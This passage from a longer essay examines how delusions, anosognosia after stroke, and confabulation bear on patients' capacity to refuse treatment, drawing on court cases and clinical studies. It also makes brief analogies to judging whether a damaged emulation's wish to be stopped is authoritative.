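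*Patient can refuse treatment* (The Independent, 1993) reports that the judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, divided the decision into three stages. A patient has to take in and retain the information about the treatment, believe it, and weigh it to make a choice. The second stage covers much of what doctors now call appreciation. Thorpe started from the presumption that any adult can decide, so C did not have to prove his capacity. He found that C had understood the information, believed it "in his own way" and made a clear choice. He granted an injunction forbidding the hospital to amputate without C's written consent, then or later.

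C kept both legs. According to The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no*, he left Broadmoor not long afterwards and lived quietly in a psychiatric hostel. Wheeler (2023), in *Capacity*, has reason to believe that he lived at least another ten years and died of heart disease. His survival doesn't show that the judge was right. On the surgeon's first estimate, most people who made C's choice would have died, and their refusals would have had just as much authority.

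### Whether the delusion drives the refusal

Sixteen years later, Baroness Hale used *Re C* to explain what capacity requires. She was writing the main opinion in an unrelated criminal appeal to the House of Lords, *R v C* (Hope, Rodger and colleagues, 2009). She wrote that C's delusions of persecution might have prevented him from weighing the information about his leg, "but they did not". She contrasted him with another deluded patient, a woman whose self-harm had left her dangerously short of haemoglobin. The woman knew that she might die without a transfusion. She refused because she believed that her blood was evil and would contaminate the new blood, leaving her with more evil blood and more likely to do evil things. The judge in her case decided that she could not weigh the information.

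Both patients understood the medical facts, but the woman's delusion gave her a reason to refuse, while C did not think his persecutors had caused the gangrene. On this view, a delusion undermines a refusal only if it contributes to the decision. One way to check is to ask whether the patient would still refuse without the false belief. English courts have long used a similar check for wills. *Test for Capacity to Execute Will* quotes the rule, from an 1870 case, that a delusion must not lead people to dispose of their property in a way they would not have chosen with a sound mind.

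*Delusions erode capacity* (Wheeler, 2021) describes a case in which the check gives a clear answer. TS, an 81-year-old man, needed a pacemaker. He agreed to one but withdrew his consent two days later. He believed that the police and the local council had poisoned him and that their torture had caused his heart trouble, and he wanted the persecution to stop before the operation. He had no objection to the pacemaker itself. Without the delusion he would have had no reason to wait. The court found that he lacked capacity and allowed the operation. His doctors could not treat the delusion first and ask him again, because antipsychotic drugs were unsafe for him until he had the pacemaker.

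C's case is less clear than Baroness Hale's remark suggests, because he also had delusions that were not about persecution. Jackson (2014), in *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB*, a judgment about another patient with schizophrenia, recalls that C talked about his international medical career while explaining his refusal. C claimed that he had never lost a patient, and he was convinced that God would not let him die. The outside psychiatrist could not tell whether C's doubts that the foot would kill him came from his illness, from ordinary conviction or from both. If C thought he would recover partly because he was a great doctor, the delusion was affecting his estimate of the risk.

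C's refusal survives this difficulty for two reasons. First, the burden of proof meant that Thorpe did not have to find that the delusions played no part, only that nobody had shown C to be incapable. Second, C said he would rather die than lose a foot. Someone with that preference will refuse amputation whether the risk of death is 5% or 85%, so correcting C's estimate would not have changed his answer. Wheeler adds that C at some stage accepted that keeping the foot might kill him. This is good evidence of his preference but not proof, since someone privately sure of surviving can easily say he would rather die.

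The 19-year-old's refusal had no such support. He never said that he would rather die than inject insulin, and he denied wanting to kill himself. He thought he would lose nothing by going without insulin.

### Refusals with several reasons

But the ghost belief was not his only reason for avoiding insulin. He had obsessive-compulsive disorder, which gave him a strong aversion to needles and numbers, both of which are part of managing type 1 diabetes every day. He had asked the doctors not to tell him his blood sugar level. He also restricted his food, liked seeing the bones under his skin, and felt guilty when he ate too much. Going without insulin causes weight loss, although Robertson and Dunn do not report that he skipped it for this reason.

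Any of these might have been enough to make him neglect his insulin. If so, he would have neglected it even without the delusion, and the check would imply that his refusal deserved the same respect as anyone else's. That seems wrong, because a patient who hates needles can weigh that against dying if he knows he will die without insulin, but not if he thinks he is already dead.

So a better question is whether the patient could weigh the real harm of refusing against the real harm of accepting. The 19-year-old could not, because he thought that refusing would do him no harm. The woman who thought her blood was evil could not either, since she knew that she might die but was comparing death with an imaginary harm. C was comparing the loss of his life with the loss of his foot, and although he may have misjudged the odds, both were real risks. Asking what the patient would do without the delusion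 is still useful for deciding what to do next. If the 19-year-old had stopped believing that he was a ghost, his doctors might still have had to treat his fear of needles.

His own values may even have favoured insulin. He is transgender and wanted a more masculine body, but his endocrinologist had stopped his testosterone because his diabetes was badly controlled. Taking insulin could have helped him restart testosterone.

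*Ethical challenges in the treatment of psychotic pregnancy denial*, a case report, suggests asking whether the patient's psychosis drives the choice or whether other people might choose the same in similar circumstances. Many people without delusions refuse amputation, which counts in C's favour, but a particular patient may still refuse because of a delusion. The woman in the report disputed her pregnancy tests and ultrasound results. After the birth she regained capacity, acknowledged the baby and asked for custody.

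### Beliefs that cannot be removed one at a time

A patient's beliefs support one another, so it is unclear what it would mean to remove only one. Banner and Szmukler (2013), in *‘Radical Interpretation’ and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, take this point from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can understand any single belief only against a background of many others. The 19-year-old's belief that he was a ghost was connected to his memory of the suicide attempt, the dead people he heard and his feeling that he was not a real person. If he had lost only that belief, he might soon have formed it again, and if he had lost the rest as well, he would have changed in so many ways that it is hard to say what he would have decided.

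Banner and Szmukler still think assessment is possible. They advise doctors to find out how a belief fits with the patient's other beliefs and past behaviour, whether it responds to argument, and whether colleagues and people who know the patient agree that something has gone wrong. This is more practical than imagining a different version of the patient, but it may be unfair to someone whose delusions are long-standing and fit well with their other beliefs and behaviour.

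Peter Jackson, the judge who recalled C's remarks, faced such a patient a year later. Jackson (2015), in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, had to decide whether surgeons could amputate the infected foot of a 73-year-old man who would otherwise die, probably within days. Mr B had been mentally ill for about fifty years and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary, which told him whether to take his medication. He also thought his leg would heal with proper care. Jackson found that Mr B lacked capacity, but refused to consider what he would want without his illness and religious beliefs, because he thought this as pointless as imagining "an unmusical Mozart".

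Because Mr B lacked capacity, Jackson had to decide whether amputation was in his best interests, and ruled that it was not. Mr B had opposed the operation for about a year and was not afraid of dying. He dreaded going into a nursing home, but even a successful amputation would probably have sent him to one, perhaps for three years. Jackson held that a person's wishes do not automatically carry less weight because the person lacks capacity. A request can therefore carry considerable weight even when the person making it fails the capacity test.

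This reasoning is hard to apply to the 19-year-old. He had believed he was a ghost for at most about three years, and an antipsychotic had already weakened his delusions. The 88-year-old who thought he was in the morgue lost that belief within two weeks of treatment. It makes much more sense to ask what such patients would want without their delusions than to ask this about a man who has heard angels for most of his life, because doctors can often treat the delusions and find out.

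A damaged emulation would usually be closer to the 19-year-old. Its operators would know roughly when the fault began, and might be able to correct it in a copy and ask whether the copy wanted to be stopped. But the correction would probably change more than one belief, so they would still have to judge whether the copy's answer should count as the original's.

### Appreciation and unusual values

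Doctors usually test appreciation by asking patients whether a treatment might help them. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, a systematic review, explains that the assessor is judging whether the patient's explanation rests on a delusion or a serious distortion of reality, not whether the answer is yes or no. A patient fails if he says that insulin cannot help because he is dead, but passes if he says that an amputation would not help because he would hate the life that followed, however strange his reasons seem to the doctor.

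Someone has to decide which beliefs are serious distortions. Banner (2012) argues in *Unreasonable reasons* that doctors cannot do this without judging how a patient ought to respond to the information, so the test never measures only mental abilities. She cites evidence that psychiatric patients who refuse treatment are especially likely to be judged incapable. In the 2014 case, Jackson warned that doctors may consider a patient capable when she accepts their advice and incapable when she rejects it. The patient, a 62-year-old woman known as JB, sometimes agreed to an amputation and sometimes refused. One psychologist assessed her capacity twice on the same day and reached opposite conclusions.

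People who are not psychiatric patients also hold fixed false beliefs. *Conspiracy theories and clinical decision-making* discusses people who refused potentially life-saving care during the COVID-19 pandemic because of conspiracy theories, which can be as impossible and as resistant to evidence as delusions. If a fixed false belief were enough to invalidate a refusal, many of these refusals would be invalid too.

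One reply is to set a high bar for finding that a patient lacks capacity. *Complexities of competency and informed consent* describes a standard under which patients lack capacity only if they deny obvious symptoms or hold plainly false beliefs about their illness. The belief that one is a ghost is plainly false. C's confidence that he would survive was a prediction that his doctors had good reason to doubt, but it turned out to be true. The standard would therefore protect him, along with most patients who disagree with their doctors.

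Hill Dickinson's *The relevance of a person’s belief in their illness and prognosis* summarises a harder, more recent case, that of Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a 19-year-old with a rare and incurable mitochondrial disorder. She did not accept her doctors' view of how the disease would progress. A judge called this a "delusion" and found that she lacked capacity to make decisions about her treatment. She died in 2023, and the Court of Appeal overturned the finding in 2024. When Parliament put the capacity test into law in 2005, it replaced Thorpe's requirement that patients believe the information with a requirement that they be able to use or weigh it. Disbelief can still be a sign that a patient is unable to do this, but it is not enough by itself to show incapacity.

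Psychiatrists often settle such cases by learning more about the patient. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of general hospital psychiatrists, describes an elderly man who refused painkillers on religious grounds. His psychiatrist first wondered whether he was psychotic, then learned that he had been staunchly religious all his life. This history showed that the refusal was his own. If he had become religious only a month earlier, his history would not have shown this, although people do sometimes genuinely convert.

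Some refusals involve no false belief. Banner discusses a woman with chronic depression who needs an operation to remove an ovarian tumour. She understands that she will probably die without it and can discuss the options, but she does not care whether she lives. Testing whether she appreciates the facts would reveal nothing wrong. *The ability to value* (2024) proposes a separate criterion for capacity, under which patients must have values and be able to access them, reason with them and act on the result. The woman might fail to meet it because depression has cut her off from things she used to care about. A doctor who thought this would have to say so openly and give evidence from her earlier life, instead of claiming that she had misunderstood her situation. But the criterion could also be misused against someone who has thought carefully and no longer wants to live.

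## Paralysed patients who say they can move: anosognosia

Patients with the Cotard delusion claim to be much worse off than they are, whereas some stroke patients claim to be better off. A stroke on the right side of the brain can paralyse the left arm and leg, and for days or weeks afterwards the patient may say that both work normally. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski named this condition anosognosia in 1914, from Greek words for "without knowledge of disease". *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) reports that Babinski considered whether his patients were pretending and concluded that they were not. He also excluded patients with dementia, so he was describing a false belief in people whose minds were otherwise fairly intact.

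### Conversations at the bedside

*The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (Shreeve, 1995) describes a 76-year-old Californian, Mrs M., several days after her stroke. Her doctor was V. S. Ramachandran, who later proposed the lost-emotion account of the Cotard delusion. Mrs M. knew that she was in hospital, that her daughter had brought her there and that it was Tuesday afternoon. She said she could use both hands. When Ramachandran asked her to point at a student with her right hand, she did. When he asked her to use her left, she did not move, and said she had not wanted to. A few minutes later she looked at the hand in her lap and said it belonged to her son, who was miles away.

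Other patients are just as confident. William O. Douglas, a justice of the US Supreme Court, had a right-hemisphere stroke in 1974 and dismissed his paralysis as a myth. Weeks later he was still inviting reporters to go hiking, and he told a visitor he had been kicking 40-yard field goals with his left leg. In Milan, the neuroscientist Edoardo Bisiach reported a 74-year-old man who said his left hand belonged to the doctor examining him. The doctor held the patient's hand between his own two and asked whether he had ever seen a man with three hands. The patient replied that a hand is the end of an arm, so a doctor with three arms must have three hands. His reasoning was logical, like that of the 19-year-old who thought a ghost did not need insulin.

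The unawareness can be selective. One of Babinski's first patients complained of an old phlebitis (an inflamed vein) but did not know that she was paralysed, according to *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou's review of the experiments, *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, notes that some patients know about a paralysed leg but not a paralysed arm. Some admit that they are paralysed and then try to walk, while others deny it but stay in bed. Showing patients the motionless limb rarely persuades them, and they may make more elaborate excuses.

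Researchers often grade the condition on a scale that Bisiach's group devised. Patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis when asked a general question about their health, and 1 if they mention it only when asked about the strength of their left limbs. They score 2 if they admit it only after the examiner has demonstrated it, and 3 if they do not admit it even then. A score of 2 or 3 usually counts as anosognosia.

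### How common it is

Estimates of how common anosognosia is vary widely, and much of the difference comes from how long after the stroke patients are tested. *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (Pacella, Foulon and colleagues, 2019) cites rates of 32% very soon after a right-hemisphere stroke, 18% within the first week and 5% at six months.

Estimates of how common anosognosia is also depend on which patients are counted. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, report it in 20–30% of patients with right-hemisphere strokes. That agrees with a 2004 study by Anthony Marcel and colleagues, who found it in 12 of 42 such patients. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) gives a lower figure, 10–18% of all acute stroke patients with weakness on one side, which presumably includes those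 with damage on the left.

People with left-hemisphere strokes also deny paralysis, but less often than those with right-hemisphere strokes. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (2025) lists older studies with rates of 4%, 14%, 16% and 23%. These may be too low, because left-hemisphere strokes often damage language, leaving some patients unable to follow the interviews used to detect denial. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, argues that the difference between the two sides is still real. It also appears when doctors briefly anaesthetise one hemisphere with a barbiturate, as they sometimes do before epilepsy surgery.

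### Why patients do not notice

Most recent explanations start from how healthy people know that they have moved. When someone decides to lift an arm, the motor system sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict what the movement will look and feel like. A process called the comparator then checks the prediction against signals from the arm and the eyes. If they match, the person has the sense of having moved, which comes mainly from the prediction. If they differ by enough, the comparator produces an error signal and the person notices that something has gone wrong. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou point out that healthy people routinely miss small errors, so anosognosia may be an extreme form of something normal.

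The neurologist Kenneth Heilman thinks these patients no longer form an intention to move the left arm, so the brain sends no command and makes no prediction. The comparator still works but has no prediction to check against the motionless arm, so the patient feels no surprise. In 1994 Heilman's group tested this idea by measuring activity in the chest muscles, which normally tense on both sides when a person squeezes something with one hand. In all the comparison subjects, both sides tensed whichever hand was squeezing. A patient with anosognosia tensed both sides when he squeezed with his good hand and neither side when asked to squeeze with the paralysed one, as though he had sent no command.

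One patient is weak evidence, and the published description suggests that he could still squeeze a little with the affected hand. Other measurements conflict with Heilman's account. When Anna Berti's group asked a completely paralysed patient with anosognosia to reach with the left arm, a muscle between the neck and the left shoulder contracted, as it did in a healthy person. The account also does not explain why some patients insist that the arm has just moved, since people who never meant to move an arm should not feel that they have moved it.

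Chris Frith and colleagues proposed in 2000 that patients do intend to move and predict the result, but that signals that the arm has not moved never arrive, because the stroke has also damaged sensation or attention to the left side. Berti and her colleagues think that the comparator itself is broken. In both accounts, nothing contradicts the prediction, so the patient experiences the intended movement as real.

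Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, used the healthy hand to detect the intention to move the paralysed one. When most people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals. The researchers blindfolded three patients with anosognosia and asked them to draw lines with the right hand and circles with the left. The paralysed left hand stayed still, but the right hand's lines became oval, about as much as in ten healthy people. The lines drawn by five patients who knew they were paralysed did not. This shows that the patients with anosognosia were trying to draw a circle, and that their claim to be drawing one reflected a real attempt. It does not show that an intact intention causes the denial, because the other five may have put less effort into an arm they knew was useless.

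In 2008 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues gave four patients with anosognosia and four without it a lifelike rubber hand, which the patients took for their own left hand. When the patients tried to move the hand and it stayed still, those with anosognosia were more likely than the others to say that it had moved. When the patients with anosognosia expected the experimenter to move it, and it stayed still, they saw correctly that it had not moved, so they were not simply ignoring the left side. The result also counts against Ramachandran's theory that a healthy right hemisphere detects anomalies of every kind and that the stroke has disabled this detector.

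A broken comparator explains why a patient thinks their paralysed arm has just moved, but not why someone who has fallen while trying to get out of bed learns nothing from the fall, or why some patients hate the arm or think it belongs to a relative.

Some researchers therefore think that patients deny the paralysis to protect themselves. In the 1950s Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn asked relatives what the patients had been like before the stroke. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, those with anosognosia had used denial to cope with problems more often than those who knew about their paralysis. The relatives had already seen the patients deny being paralysed, which may have affected what they remembered. Gainotti adds Babinski's observation that some of his patients had been very afraid of paralysis for years and then seemed not to notice it when it happened.

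The main difficulty for this account is that a left-hemisphere stroke is just as frightening, yet fewer people deny its effects. Weinstein himself later accepted that motivation alone could not explain the difference. In *The Affective Modulation of Motor Awareness in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) gave 11 patients with anosognosia and 10 without it a word test unrelated to movement. They praised the patients after the easy part, criticised them after the hard part, and asked about the paralysis before and after each kind of feedback. Praise made no difference, but after criticism the patients with anosognosia became more aware of their paralysis. If their denial were a defence against bad news, criticism should presumably have strengthened it. Criticism came second for nearly everyone, so repeated questioning may have increased their awareness, although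 the researchers reversed the order for two patients as a check.

### Where the damage is

Pacella and colleagues carried out the largest study of the lesions, with 174 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, of whom 95 had anosognosia and 79 were paralysed but aware of it. They traced the damage on each patient's brain scan and estimated which long-distance connections it had cut. They then looked for damage that distinguished the two groups, after allowing for age, lesion size, memory, neglect of the left side and time since the stroke.

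They found disconnections in three systems: a loop of areas that prepare and monitor movements; part of the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, memory and beliefs about oneself; and a network that directs attention to important events. Damage to any one system did not fully explain the syndrome, and the best prediction came from combining the disconnections with direct damage to the insula and two other regions. On this view, damage to the movement loop prevents a patient from noticing that an arm has not moved, and the rest of the damage prevents the patient from concluding, over days of failures and corrections, that it is paralysed. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, who had earlier given the comparator the leading role, co-wrote the study.

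Most of the study's scans were CT scans, which show less detail than MRI, and the researchers inferred the disconnections from the position of the damage without measuring them. They tested patients about five weeks after the stroke on average, when many milder cases would already have recovered. But Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020) used a similar method on different patients and also argue, in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, that several networks are involved. If so, a single local fault in an emulation might not produce anosognosia, while a wrong constant affecting synapses throughout the brain could disturb all three systems at once.

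### Signs that patients register the paralysis

Patients who verbally deny a deficit may still show through their behaviour or reaction times that they register it. Researchers call this implicit awareness, and experiments have given conflicting results about how common it is.

Ramachandran offered three patients with anosognosia a choice between a one-handed task, such as stacking blocks, for a small prize and a two-handed task, such as tying a bow, for a larger one. Patients who secretly knew they were paralysed would be expected to choose the one-handed task, as two patients aware of their paralysis did without hesitation. *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (1995) reports that the patients with anosognosia chose the two-handed task on 17 of 18 trials. They failed every time, showed no frustration and chose it again. Ramachandran concluded that they had no hidden knowledge of the paralysis.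 One of them later told a student that she had tied a shoelace "with both hands", which he thought was an odd detail to mention, but a single remark is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

Reaction times suggest the opposite. Nardone and colleagues (2007) had patients respond to a target while distracting words appeared. Patients who knew they were paralysed responded faster when the words were threatening and related to disability. Those words slowed patients with anosognosia, which the researchers compared with repression.

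Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, tested 14 paralysed patients, seven of whom had anosognosia. The patients had to finish sentences with an unrelated word, which meant suppressing the obvious one. The sentences were about paralysis, other unpleasant things or neutral topics. Compared with the aware patients, those with anosognosia were slower on the sentences about paralysis than on the other unpleasant ones. But they rated the sentences about paralysis as having nothing to do with them. Six of the seven showed this pattern individually.

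Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, looked instead for patients whose movements showed awareness of a paralysis they denied. They found this implicit awareness in five of 12 patients with anosognosia. Trying to perform an action made three of the 12 more willing to admit their paralysis. Gianna Cocchini and colleagues saw the same reaction in NS, a 27-year-old man they studied more than a year after his head injury. When asked to lift his paralysed arm, he tried hard and then said in surprise, "oh, dear me, it's not moving", but his awareness did not last.

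Implicit awareness was absent in Ramachandran's patients, present in fewer than half of Moro's and in nearly all of Fotopoulou's. The tests make different demands. Choosing a prize is a deliberate decision, and a patient may register the paralysis enough to hesitate over a sentence but not enough to plan around it. The patients probably differ too, but nobody has established how. The one patient in Fotopoulou's study without implicit awareness had more damage to the surface of the brain, while Moro's group linked its absence to damage in the white matter underneath.

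The meaning of the slow responses is also uncertain. In *Unconscious interference without conscious re-representation* (2010), Fotopoulou suggests that the failures are "selectively, purposefully, yet unconsciously forgotten". A simpler explanation is that the patients have spent days disagreeing with doctors and relatives who tell them they are paralysed. Paralysis may have become a sore point even for patients with no hidden knowledge of it, as theft might for someone wrongly accused of stealing. Comparing them with aware patients doesn't easily rule this out, because aware patients hear as much about paralysis but have no reason to argue.

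### Judging another person's paralysis

The way a question is asked can change a patient's answer. Marcel's group asked patients how well they could walk in their present state, compared with normal. Some who said they could walk well recognised the paralysis when asked how the examiner would manage in the same condition. Both answers depend on the state of the patient's own legs, so the patients must have had the relevant information. Some also became more aware when the examiner asked in a confiding tone whether the arm was ever "naughty". A purely motor theory can't easily explain this effect of tone and wording.

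Scientific American's *Mind Over Body* reports that two researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that some patients with anosognosia also misjudge other people's paralysis. These patients watched another paralysed patient fail to move and said that he or she was moving. The damaged regions may represent other people's movements as well as the patient's own, in which case asking a patient about someone else would not avoid the problem. Similarly, two copies of an emulation with the same fault would not be a reliable check on each other.

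### The cold-water test

Running cold water into the ear, usually the left, can briefly make some of these patients aware of their paralysis. Miller and Ngo (2007), in *Studies of caloric vestibular stimulation*, explain that the cold moves the fluid in the balance organs, as though the head were turning. After 10 to 20 seconds the eyes begin to jerk from side to side and the person feels dizzy. The resulting signals mainly activate the opposite side of the brain, including the insula and areas near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, which are among the regions that strokes damage in anosognosia.

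Bisiach and his colleagues used this on a woman in her eighties who said that her left arm was her mother's. She explained that her mother had gone home from hospital and left it behind in the bed. After the cold water, she said the arm was her own. The effect lasted between 15 seconds and two hours in different trials, and each time she went back to saying it was her mother's. "Look, it's queer, but that's how it is," she told them.

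Ramachandran then tried it on his paper's patient BM, who is evidently Shreeve's Mrs M. He and two colleagues poured cold water into her left ear and waited for the eye movements. They asked her whose arm was lying in her lap, and she said it was hers. She also said it was paralysed. When Ramachandran asked how long it had been like that, she correctly replied that she had been unable to move it for several days. While the effect lasted, she seemed not to remember ever denying the paralysis. When it wore off several hours later, she denied the paralysis again and did not remember admitting it.

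The phrase "several days" is the most striking part, because Berti's account does not explain it. The water might have revived what was left of the comparator, which would explain why BM could admit that her arm was not moving now, but a revived comparator would not give her information about the previous week. Ramachandran concluded that her brain had been recording the paralysis all along and that the water had let a "repressed" memory surface. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion from the choice test that such patients have no hidden knowledge. But BM may have worked out the duration on the spot, once she could see that she was paralysed. She knew that she was in hospital, and people had been telling her for days that her left side was paralysed.

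Later cases confirm the effect, though there are few of them. *Remission of anosognosia for right hemiplegia and neglect after caloric vestibular stimulation* (Ronchi and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient with left-hemisphere damage who denied a paralysis on the right. The denial improved greatly after the treatment, but the patient's language difficulties did not change, so the water had not simply made the patient more alert. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* (2020) describes three more patients. One had shaken his limp left hand with his right to prove that it moved. Another had admitted to some trouble with her arm but added that "anyway I'm not left-handed". After the cold water, all three were fully aware of their deficits.

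### Watching a video of oneself

Video can have a longer-lasting effect. In 2009 Fotopoulou and colleagues filmed a woman with severe anosognosia as she answered questions about her left arm and failed to reach out with it. When they showed her the film, she recognised at once that she was paralysed, and she never went back to denying it. People watching a film of themselves see their bodies from outside, and they are not trying to move, so they have no predicted movement to mistake for a real one. Because she recovered immediately, the researchers could not tell whether seeing herself from outside or not trying to move had made the difference.

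Kim and colleagues reviewed nine treatment studies and found that video feedback, and training in which patients analyse their own failed movements, had longer-lasting effects than treatments designed for neglect. Most of the studies described one patient or a small number, and few had a comparison group. Anosognosia usually fades without treatment, so it is hard to tell whether treatment caused a patient's recovery, though less so when the recovery happens within minutes. In 2024, Allum and colleagues described a man who improved dramatically with video feedback and then relapsed.

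### What happens to the patients' mood

The woman who recovered awareness after seeing the film also reported a much worse mood, the only other change her doctors could detect. She later said she had kept hoping she could move. Allum's patient found the change extremely distressing, and after several sessions he tried to avoid further ones. Besharati and colleagues mention other patients who became depressed as their awareness returned, and some who had brief episodes of awareness and depression when they discussed loss in psychotherapy.

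Patients who are unaware of their paralysis can still be unhappy. The families of Babinski's patients thought their relatives were happy as long as nobody told them the truth, and asked him to leave them undisturbed. Unaware patients do tend to score lower than other stroke patients on questionnaires about depression and anxiety, but more sensitive tests find that they can feel these emotions as much as anyone. Some direct these emotions at other things and become exasperated by trivial disappointments. Langer and Bogousslavsky cite a study that found depression equally often in patients with and without anosognosia, and another in which stroke patients who denied their illness early on were less afraid but more often depressed later.

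A patient who says "my arm is fine, and I'm not upset" may therefore be wrong about the arm but right about their mood, or wrong about both. The paralysis shows only that the first claim is false, so observers have to judge mood separately, from things like sleep, tears, appetite and irritability.

### The restored answer and the usual one

BM sincerely gave two incompatible answers about the state of her arm. The one she gave during the cold-water test clearly counts, because it was true. If she had needed to decide whether to go home and live alone, the time to ask her would have been during the test, since she lacked appreciation for the rest of the day. She denied her paralysis most of the time, but that doesn't make her denials more authoritative, because the damage that caused them was always present.

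But her doctors trusted the answer she gave under the effect of the cold water because they had examined her arm and knew it was paralysed. Suppose she had instead been calmly saying that she wanted to live, and had asked to die while the effect lasted. No physical examination could have shown them which statement to believe. The water might have removed a fault that was hiding her real wish, or it might have disturbed her mood. The second possibility is serious because the procedure makes people dizzy and stimulates regions involved in emotion, and Miller and Ngo propose it as a treatment for mania and depression.

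Examiners would learn more from a temporary restoration, a brief reversal of a deficit that lets them question the patient again, if they mixed questions whose answers they can check with questions whose answers they can't. If a patient becomes right about her arm, her leg and the date, they have some reason to trust what she says about her wishes. This is only partial evidence, because unawareness is selective and a treatment may remove it for one deficit but not another.

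Someone who has just discovered that half of her body is paralysed may want to die that afternoon and feel differently a month later. BM had a few hours, and she could not weigh her two points of view against each other because she seemed to remember only one at a time. Operators could let a repaired copy of an emulation run for months, and show it recordings of what it used to say, before it had to answer. If it still wanted to stop, its request would have much more authority than one made in the first hour. Operators would also have to decide whether to restore insight at all. Allum's patient tried to avoid the videos because they distressed him, a reason that does not depend on any false belief about his arm.

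### When a patient says that nothing is wrong

People usually investigate when someone reports a problem and accept it when someone says they are fine. Anosognosia shows why this is a mistake when the speaker's brain is damaged. On the 32% estimate, a doctor who only asked patients about their limbs soon after a right-hemisphere stroke would miss about a third of those with paralysis, because the stroke has damaged both their movement and their ability to notice its loss. Kim and colleagues report that patients with anosognosia stay longer in rehabilitation, take less part in therapy, fall more often and recover less well.

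An emulation that cheerfully agrees to keep running may be as wrong about its condition as the one in the burning room, and its consent would then have as little authority.

Doctors detect anosognosia by asking patients to do something, watching, and then asking whether they did it. Operators could test an emulation's memory, vision or control of a simulated body in the same way, by comparing what it says with a record of what it did. Pain and fear are harder to check, because there is no equivalent of a motionless arm. The nearest equivalent might be a test like Fotopoulou's sentences, which could show that a topic affects the emulation even if it denies this, but a slow response would not show whether the emulation was suffering.

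## Patients who invent reasons for what they feel and do: confabulation

Mrs M. said that her paralysed left hand had not moved because she had not wanted it to. This was confabulation, a false account given in good faith. People who ask to be stopped usually say why, so anyone judging the request needs to know how far to trust a sincere explanation.

Neurologists see confabulation mostly in patients with damaged memories. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on confabulation in everyday life, describes Henry, a man with frontal lobe damage who correctly says that he is married and has four children. He thinks he has been married for four months, but it has been 30 years. When asked how he can have four children already, he says they are adopted, which is also untrue. He gets the length of his marriage wrong because his memory is poor, and he invented the adoption to explain the children,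 but he believes both statements.

Henry's confabulations are provoked, meaning he produces them in reply to questions. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* notes that healthy people occasionally do the same, especially in experiments. Spontaneous confabulations arise without a question, and some patients act on them. The psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer made a similar distinction in 1901. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, he called the milder kind "confabulation of embarrassment" because he thought these patients were covering a gap in memory.

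Many patients who confabulate have Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory that follows a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), most often in heavy drinkers. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes one such drinker, AB, who went on confabulating for weeks after her doctors gave her thiamine. Her drinking had seemed enough to explain the confabulation, but about a month after she came into hospital, they found a large cancer of the cervix. Although the cancer had not yet visibly spread to her brain, they concluded that it had made the confabulation more vivid and longer-lasting.

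### Memories that no longer apply

*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery) at the front of her brain. She was convinced that she worked there, and she kept walking out of her therapy sessions to see patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. Nothing on the ward changed either woman's mind. Their ideas came from their real careers, and they were acting on old habits as if those habits still applied.

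Schnider thinks that the brain normally filters memories using the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eye sockets that signals when a thought has nothing to do with the present. If the region is damaged, the signal never comes, and every thought feels as though it were about the present.

He tests this with pictures. People look at a long series and say, for each picture, whether it has already appeared in that series. The first run only tests memory. They then repeat the task with the same pictures. Now everything looks familiar, so they have to separate what they saw a minute ago from what they saw in the earlier run. Healthy people make very few mistakes. Patients with amnesia who do not confabulate get no worse from one run to the next. But patients like the psychiatrist and the lawyer more and more often mistook a picture's first appearance in a run for a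 repeat, even when the runs were 30 to 60 minutes apart.

Several other findings support the theory. Patients who made more false alarms were more confused about the date, the place and their own situation. When their performance on the test recovered, they also stopped confabulating and acting on their false ideas. When Schnider superimposed the brain damage of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months, it overlapped most in the area that healthy people use for the test, though this does not show that everyone with damage there will confabulate. Scalp recordings from healthy people show that the brain treats out-of-date pictures differently after 200–300 milliseconds, before the person consciously recognises them at 400–600 milliseconds. If the brain sorts out-of-date thoughts this early, a confabulating patient's thought already feels true by the time they are aware of it,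 which would explain why arguing with these patients achieves so little.

Schnider suggests that the filter grew out of a much older ability of animals to stop responding to a signal that no longer brings a reward. In one experiment, patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the rule as well as other patients with amnesia, but they had more trouble switching to the other face when the rule changed. The lawyer made the same kind of error when she kept expecting a court and colleagues, although day after day she found neither.

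The evidence fits together well, although nearly all of it comes from Schnider's own group. The theory also covers only part of confabulation. Henry's "four months" could be an old memory out of place, but he never had a memory of adopting his children. Schnider restricts the theory to patients who act on their false ideas, and treats the stories they tell to justify themselves as a separate matter.

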